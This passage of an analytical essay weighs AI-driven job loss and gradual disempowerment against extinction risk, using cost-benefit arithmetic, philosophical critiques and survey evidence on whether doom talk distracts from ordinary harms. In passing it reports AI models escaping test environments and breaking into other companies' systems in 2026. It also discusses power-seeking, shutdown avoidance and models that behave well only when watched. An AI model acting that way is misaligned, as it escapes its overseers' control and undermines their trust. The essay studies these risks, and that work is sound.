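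These replies are much stronger for the distant future than for the next few years, when governments will still need workers and taxpayers. That is a reason to act early, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. People might be safer still if they owned shares in AI companies, because a government can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate property. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English aristocrats, who owned most of the land before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, though, so owning shares might at least protect people from poverty.

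Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence against the third step. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and don't want to support their parents alone. Pensioners also paid taxes for decades, and many own homes and shares. If nobody worked, no group of voters would be both useful to the state and determined to protect the rest. Still, pensions show that laws and habits can protect people long after employers stop needing them, so governments could take generations to stop serving people who are no longer needed.

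Doing essential work doesn't guarantee power either. Work gives people influence when they can safely refuse to do it. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, but they can't vote and the government can deport them.

The ability to refuse orders matters most in the army and the police. If a president loses an election and won't leave, soldiers and police officers have to decide whom to obey. The American armed forces and police employ about two million people, a little over 1% of the country's workers. Replacing them with obedient machines would hardly affect the unemployment rate, but it could threaten democracy more than replacing every accountant and lawyer. Lasting loss of control could therefore happen without mass job loss, and it isn't inevitable after mass job loss while people still hold these posts.

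### Could people stop a slow process?

A change that takes decades gives people time to notice it and object. Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing the public as mostly passive in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička says that in their accounts each harm makes the next one worse and almost nothing counteracts this. This objection challenges the fourth and fifth steps, that institutions fail to correct one another and that the loss becomes permanent.

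Industrial change has often provoked resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better placed to organise, since many will be skilled professionals. Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would go the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

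Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest. They also argue that countries that protect their citizens' influence could lose wealth and power to those that don't. The machine-breakers aren't a reassuring example either, because both movements failed to stop the machines, and hand-loom weavers' pay never recovered.

Whether people correct a slow danger seems to depend on how much the remedy costs. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers soon found substitutes. Governments have known about climate change for about as long, but global emissions are far higher now than in 1987 because fossil fuels were much harder to replace. Limiting AI would probably be expensive too, especially for the countries and companies that gain most from it. Jedlička is right that conflict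 is likely, which makes it less plausible that people would lose power gradually and without a fight, but also accepts that governments could suppress such a conflict and end up stronger.

### Is "existential" the right word?

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews *Obsolete*, a book by the journalist Garrison Lovely. The summary above the review originally listed "extreme labor market disruption" among AI's existential risks, but a later version calls them "major threats". Lovely himself argues more carefully that AI's present harms and possible catastrophes both come from competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. He also thinks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most valuable work better than people) as a machine for producing labour itself. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he writes that the only adequate answer to machines that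 fully replace human labour is to stop.

The objection to the original summary is that it uses the word "existential" too broadly for the word to be useful. If a very bad labour market counts as an existential risk, so do most wars and depressions, and people would need a new word for dangers from which humanity can't recover. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country recovered.

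Toby Ord's wording, which Kasirzadeh quotes, is stricter still. He reserves "existential catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that are bad only in total. That seems too narrow, because a dictatorship that took thirty years to become unbreakable would be just as permanent as one that seized power overnight, and Greaves's test of lost expected value would treat them much the same. Permanence matters more than speed, so gradual disempowerment would qualify if it happened as Kulveit and colleagues describe and people lost enough by it, but unemployment alone would not. Ord's term "risk factor" suits extreme job loss better. He uses it for things, such as great-power war, that make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one.

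### Early signs

High unemployment could accompany either a hard transition or a lasting loss of control, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of GDP that goes to AI systems, separately from the shares that go to workers and owners. They would also track how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its role in courts, lawmaking and security. Drago and Laine would look at where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

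The table applies these ideas to the two outcomes.

| What to watch | Hard transition | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | Still comes largely from people's work and spending | Comes mostly from a few AI companies |
| Support for people without work | Voters can increase it when companies object | Officials or companies can cut it without fearing voters |
| Elections | New governments change policy | Governments change but policy doesn't |
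| Army and police | People can refuse orders | Machines carry out most orders |
| Decisions made by AI | People understand them and sometimes reverse them | Nobody can reverse them without serious disruption |

No single row is enough on its own, since Norway draws a large share of its revenue from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. No one knows how far these measures could move before the change became irreversible.

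Disputes in which ordinary people want something that AI's owners don't would show more about who holds power. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI, partly because the studios couldn't make films without them. A similar strike in 2035 might fail because the studios no longer needed writers. If the writers then persuaded a legislature to protect them and the studios obeyed, people would have lost economic power but kept political power. If the legislature passed the law but nobody could enforce it, people would have lost political power too.

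## Should a chance of extinction come before likely economic harm?

Some people have probably already lost their jobs to AI, and many more probably will. AI may never kill everyone. People who would put extinction first have to explain why a small chance of it should outweigh nearly certain harm.

### The case for putting extinction first

The argument doesn't need to mention future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such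 a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that risk comes from AI.

The result depends on Ord's estimates, which are one philosopher's judgement. Shulman and Thornley also treat his 10% estimate for AI as a chance of mass death, although Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes outcomes that people would survive. But even if the true risk were a fifth as large, it would be about twice the risk from cars, so the argument would still have force.

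People who put extinction first also want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. A government that does too little for displaced workers, by contrast, can see the results and do more the following year. Societies have mostly learned to manage dangerous technologies by making mistakes and correcting them.

Counting future generations makes the stakes of extinction vastly larger. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second many times worse because it would also prevent every later life. In 2013, Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives of a century each. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage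 point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to concern for the distant future, but they think this version goes too far. A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never agree. Shulman and Thornley would rather have governments count only the people alive today, and they expect this to reduce the risk by almost as much.

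### A break-even probability

How likely would extinction have to be to match the harm from layoffs? Suppose AI displaces 9% of the world's 3.5 billion workers, and each of them loses 1.5 years of life:

0.09 × 3.5 billion × 1.5 = about 470 million life-years

Extinction would cost 8 billion people about 40 years each:

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion life-years

The two expected losses are equal if the probability of extinction is 470 million ÷ 320 billion, or about 0.15%.

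Each number rests on assumptions. The 9% is Goldman Sachs's upper estimate for American workers and is probably too high for countries where fewer people work in offices. The calculation also treats those layoffs as certain. The 1.5 years comes from long-serving Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs at about 40, so it is probably too high for a young programmer. If displaced workers lost only half a year each, the break-even probability would fall to 0.05%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding the result. The calculation also assumes that everyone would die at once, that a year of life counts equally whoever loses it and whenever, that AI brings no benefits, and that people not yet born don't count.

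It also leaves out misery and lost income. Suppose losing a job makes the next twenty years of a worker's life 10% less worth living, equivalent to losing another two years of life, and cuts the worker's earnings by 15% over the same period, a loss of three years' pay. We can convert pay into years of life using a figure from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over 40 remaining years, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption, so three years' pay is worth about two-thirds of a year of life.

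| Harm counted | Life-years lost per displaced worker | Total | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier death | 1.5 | 470 million | 0.15% |
| Earlier death and misery | 3.5 | 1.1 billion | 0.34% |
| Earlier death, misery and lost pay | 4.2 | 1.3 billion | 0.41% |
| All three, if AI displaces half of all workers | 4.2 | 7.3 billion | 2.3% |

The last two rows probably count some harm twice, because losing income is part of what makes people miserable.

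Published estimates fall on both sides of these break-even probabilities. The median sceptic in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, which is below the figure in every row. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, between the figures in the second and third rows, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, above them all. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the break-even probability in the first row falls to about one in two billion, so almost anyone who admits any risk would have to put extinction first.

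### What another billion dollars would achieve

We should decide where to put additional money or effort by how much harm it would prevent, not by which problem is larger. Heart disease kills far more people than measles does, but a government with a little money to spare may save more lives by vaccinating children against measles.

Suppose the probability of extinction is 1%. The expected loss is then 3.2 billion life-years, nearly seven times the loss in the first row of the table. If another $1 billion of safety research would cut the risk by a ten-thousandth, from 1% to 0.9999%, it would save an expected 320,000 life-years. If the same money spent on displaced workers would prevent a thousandth of the harm to them, it would save 470,000. The money should then go to the workers, even though their expected loss is smaller. If the research were twice as effective, the research should get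 the money instead.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. The first projects in a neglected field are often the most productive, which favours safety research as long as few people do it. But researchers can't easily tell whether they have lowered the risk of extinction at all, whereas an employment office can count the people who found work.

Jones tries to include effectiveness explicitly. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. People could sensibly pay that over a decade or two because they stand to lose decades of life.

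In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Jones gives no weight to future generations and concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions stay the same.

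The baseline result in Jones's March 2025 draft, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the draft's own value of life. That spending would cost each American about $134,000 and, by Jones's figures, cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one. If that were corrected, the baseline assumptions would justify spending nothing on reducing the risk, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

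The published chapter keeps Jones's conclusion from the simulations that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. By a simpler calculation, spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person and is justified if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would therefore have to believe that the money could remove about a twelfth of it, while for someone who puts it at 0.05%, even removing the whole risk would not justify the spending.

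*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similarly large figure. It finds that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%. But the model assumes that this payment removes the risk completely, which no real programme can guarantee. Both papers make a good case that preventing extinction would be worth a great deal, but they have no evidence about how much spending would reduce the risk.

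### Does a vast future settle the matter?

The philosopher David Thorstad has spent several papers attacking the arithmetic behind claims like Bostrom's. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r, the risk of extinction per century, is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk is. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth just one more century, because the same danger returns in the next. In this model, then, pessimism about extinction doesn't make prevention more valuable, although pessimists usually think it does.

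They can escape this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, it is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

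Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to get its risk of extinction below two in a million per century and keep it there. A change that sounds tiny therefore requires enormous success in keeping the risk low, mostly by people who haven't been born yet. Estimates also go wrong when they ignore other dangers that might kill the people a project saves. In its most favourable version, one estimate for protection against engineered pandemics was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% per century raised this to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

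*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, replies that these corrections are far too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Preventing extinction would then be a hundred times less valuable, but that hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 people. Advanced AI could also bring about that safe state, a possibility Thorstad deliberately sets aside. A commenter on the reply points out that the argument now needs more assumptions, including that a technology able to kill everyone could also remove nearly every other danger.

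The dispute matters much less to someone who counts only people alive today. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion life-years, more than the 320 billion in the break-even calculation. Thorstad's corrections greatly weaken the claim that extinction outranks everything else however unlikely it is, but they barely change the comparison with layoffs.

### Would a capable AI seek that much power?

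Thorstad also doubts the probability of extinction. The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI system will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about the consequences that they would disempower all of humanity to get what they want.

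Researchers have many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal. Developers trained one system to open chests with keys, but it began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that the worst examples come from very simple systems, while language models learn from nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons.

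Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that an agent would avoid being shut down under most ways of rearranging its preferences among outcomes. He says the result doesn't establish which preferences training will produce. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

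His objections show that the best-known arguments do little to explain how some misbehaviour would lead to a takeover. The reply about GPT-4o is weaker, because a model can describe the right action without taking it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments in 2026, even though they could presumably have explained why they shouldn't. But they didn't try to disempower anyone, so these incidents don't show how misbehaviour would lead to a takeover either.

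Refuting an argument that AI will take over also doesn't show that takeover is impossible. With a break-even probability as low as 0.15%, someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections and still think the risk large enough to matter. He doesn't claim otherwise, but he asks that stronger policies be based on stronger arguments.

### The case for putting ordinary harms first

Governments usually give priority to problems they can observe and know how to treat. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sorts the risks of AI by these two criteria. Job displacement, bias and concentrated power are observable, and job displacement, at least, is highly treatable. Superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals is hypothetical, and El Louadi thinks almost nothing can be done about it yet because nobody can design controls for a system that doesn't exist.

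Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which measures exposure to AI rather than lost work, and his account of what AI can't do predates the advances of 2026. His practical point still holds, because governments already know how to pay unemployment benefits, subsidise wages and fund training. These remedies work imperfectly, but governments can use them without first settling how a superintelligence would behave.

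Fairness is a different reason to put economic harm first. Adding up life-years lets a small chance of harm to billions of people outweigh a severe loss to a particular person. Some philosophers reject this addition and compare people's claims one at a time. At a 1% risk of extinction, each person alive loses 0.4 expected years of life, or about five months. A displaced worker loses 1.5 years. If the person with the most to lose has the strongest claim, the worker comes first unless the risk of extinction exceeds 3.75%, which is 25 times the earlier break-even figure.

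This argument works best for people who have already lost their jobs. Before the layoffs, nobody knows who will be affected, so each worker has a 9% chance of losing 1.5 years of life. That is an expected loss of about seven weeks, and the break-even probability falls back to about 0.34%. Displaced workers also have an interest in preventing extinction, since they would die in it too. Still, a company or government that has caused someone's loss may owe that person help, and protecting humanity in general doesn't meet that obligation.

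The calculation that puts preventing extinction first can also justify almost any action with a tiny chance of helping. With 10^16 future lives at stake, holding a committee meeting that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth a million life-years, as much as saving 25,000 people who each have 40 years left. Philosophers call a willingness to follow such reasoning fanaticism. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people needn't maximise expected value and may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But the worst outcome might be a long and miserable future, so a sufficiently cautious person who counts future lives could prefer extinction.

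People who put extinction first can answer that they don't think the probability is tiny. Most people wear seat belts against a risk of less than 1%. The objection is decisive against someone who would ignore unemployment for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the future, but it has little force against someone like Hubinger, whose estimate is over 10%.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather not choose priorities by multiplying probabilities. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a good estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers' accident data, or an exact model, such as the rules of poker. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither, and forecasters' figures often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that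 the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is.

They also expect society to have time to adapt. An AI developer can improve a model quickly, but other people have to build useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Electric power hardly raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In dangerous work, testing and regulation slow adoption further. They argue that an AI system that took orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

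Drastic prevention could therefore do more harm than good. If governments let only a few companies build advanced AI, those companies would gain power over everyone else, and one flaw in a widely used model could affect every business that relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. They say that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

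One reply is that a government still makes a decision about extinction risk when it refuses to estimate the probability. If it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were low enough to ignore. It also doesn't need a precise figure, since Shulman and Thornley point out that it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and someone who fears a 5% chance of extinction can agree with them about that.

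*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts that AI will affect society slowly even if its capabilities leap ahead, and argues that a breakthrough therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind. The economic record so far supports that prediction. AI models solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, yet American unemployment stayed low.

The safety half looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it, but the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were still being tested. Slow adoption also doesn't delay attacks the way it delays changes to office work, because someone can use AI against a hospital that has never installed it. OpenAI's Astra has already reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. This makes the prediction that AI will help defenders more than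 attackers much more important. The prediction could still be right, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

Two of their more specific forecasts are also in doubt. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute has projected that language models will match superforecasters by about mid-2027, which would still not mean beating them. A 2025 experiment found that GPT-4 was often more persuasive than people in short debates when given some information about its opponent, but changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

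Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without the other. That is a reasonable position on the evidence of 2026.

### Where one policy can serve both aims

Some critics think that preventing extinction from AI needs no special effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their argument that AI can threaten human existence only through human failings, such as carelessness or greed. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so we have little need to devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. That conclusion is doubtful. Better labour law and more honest companies would help in many ways, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to detect a model that behaves well only while its developers are watching.

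Policies to prevent extinction and policies to prevent everyday harm still overlap a lot. Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists policies that would help whether or not superintelligence is coming, such as requiring companies to disclose what they know, report accidents and protect whistleblowers, and hiring more technical experts in government. Incident reports can reveal both chatbots that encourage suicide and models that evade their developers' control. Shulman and Thornley's proposals for pandemics, such as better protective equipment and safer laboratories, would also save lives in ordinary outbreaks.

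Other measures serve only one aim. Wage subsidies do little to prevent extinction, and refuges built to help survivors restart civilisation do nothing for unemployed workers. Money spent on one cannot be spent on the other, but a rich country can afford some of each.

The harder conflicts arise when a measure that reduces one danger increases another. Letting anyone download and modify powerful models promotes competition, which may prevent a few companies from taking most of the gains from AI, but nobody can then withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Licensing only a handful of developers makes them easier to supervise but gives them more economic and political power. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness for now and advise governments to be ready to change course.

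A pause in AI development might serve both aims by giving researchers more time and letting workers keep their jobs for longer, but it would also delay any benefits. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction a serious subject, now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

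That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. A rough calculation shows why. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of humanity, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if superintelligence cures only some causes of death, or if only rich people can afford the cures.

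In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it as a case for speed. Bostrom replied that it considers only the interests of existing people, and that he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A dying patient of 80 might reasonably accept a 20% chance of death for a cure, but the same gamble would be forced on a healthy child.

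The case for a pause therefore depends on what people do with the time. A one-year pause could justify the deaths from delayed cures if researchers used it to learn to detect deceptive models, and it would also give governments a year to prepare for layoffs. But the pause would delay the cures without reducing the danger if developers merely waited or less careful rivals caught up.

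## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from ordinary harms?

A rich country can pay for work to prevent both extinction and unemployment, but its people have limited attention. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who said, "I worry that the focus on existential risk is stealing all the attention." He agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he also wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them, and he is worried about what AI is doing to schools. He thinks that if the public panics about everyone dying, nobody will be able to discuss anything else.

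Like Bender and Hanna, the journal *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, when it told its readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which replies to that editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Researchers call the general idea the distraction hypothesis, and it can mean several things:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about job loss, bias or misinformation.
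- News outlets that report on extinction report less on ordinary harms.
- Donors and governments spend money on extinction that they would otherwise spend on ordinary harms.
- Lawmakers use up their time on future dangers.
- AI companies gain influence, because talk of extinction makes them look powerful and responsible.

Some of these claims could be true and others false, and most of the good evidence is about people's worries.

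### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

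Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

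Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction three or four would probably have appeared significant by chance.

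| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
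| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe somewhat more seriously. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to a little over a quarter of the readers moving up one point. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which fits the distraction hypothesis but was not quite statistically significant after the correction. The third study, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random, found a small, insignificant rise. The fall was therefore probably due to chance, but the third study included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

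In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. Perhaps many people were already near the top of the scale, or didn't picture literal extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because someone can think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it more than present harms.

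In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and compared their answers before and after. After reading, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. They also blamed developers for harm caused by AI about as much as before, which is some evidence against the fear that doom stories make people blame companies less.

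Three years of prominent warnings about extinction don't seem to have made people forget about jobs either. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that worry about job loss was still rising in June 2026.

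Coxon's thread reached far more people than any experiment could. Three weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money.

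A weakness of all these studies is that asking people about job loss makes them think about it, even if they would otherwise be distracted from it. The ratings also don't show how people divide their limited attention. A person can give every problem ten out of ten, but an hour of television spent on extinction can't also be spent on schools. The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people dismiss ordinary harms, but they provide little evidence about what people discuss when nobody is asking them questions, or about what governments do.

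### What the news covers

The hypothesis is worth taking seriously where news is concerned, because a big story can push out a smaller one and victims can lose help as a result. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games, apparently because the Games kept the disaster out of the news.

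Counts of AI coverage, however, don't show extinction crowding out everything else. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of AI's negative effects from 16,312 articles. Societal risks, a broad category, appeared in 50.6% of the sampled articles and existential risks in 7.24%.

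A second international count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that outlets emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks. They gave less space to risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much. The press therefore seems to have neglected an ordinary harm, and one that matters in the chatbot deaths. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading US daily newspapers stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

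Many people in the industry have the opposite impression. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who complain in private about coverage obsessed with "killer robots". These scientists may remember the alarming stories best, and article counts give a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. Both international counts ended more than a year before Coxon resigned, so Mollick could be right about autumn 2026 even if he would have been wrong about 2024.

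Stories about extinction may also displace stories about ordinary harms less than the Olympics displace news of an earthquake, because a reporter who starts covering AI with a story about extinction may go on to write about layoffs. Concern about ordinary harms can also draw attention to extinction. Complaints about these harms were already having political effects before September. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres. If he is right that this anger prepared the audience for Coxon, then a dispute about electricity bills helped bring attention to extinction.

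### Where the money comes from

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, estimates in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, if not more. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to three donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud.

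A billion dollars is a lot for a research field, and a few rich people have clearly had a large say in which questions researchers study. But we can't show that this drew money away from ordinary harms without knowing what the donors would have funded otherwise. Moskovitz's foundation also pays for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparation, so without AI safety the money might well have gone there instead of to research on biased hiring software. Other donors have funded work on ordinary harms. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to work on AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education and democracy.

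Researchers' time is harder to replace than donors' money. A computer scientist who spends five years studying deceptive models can't spend those years studying discrimination, and young researchers tend to choose subjects that grants will fund. This would be a distraction even if no donor had moved money from one subject to the other. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers this affects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the distraction claim contested and treats the effects on funding, public agendas and regulators' attention as open questions.

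### What lawmakers have passed

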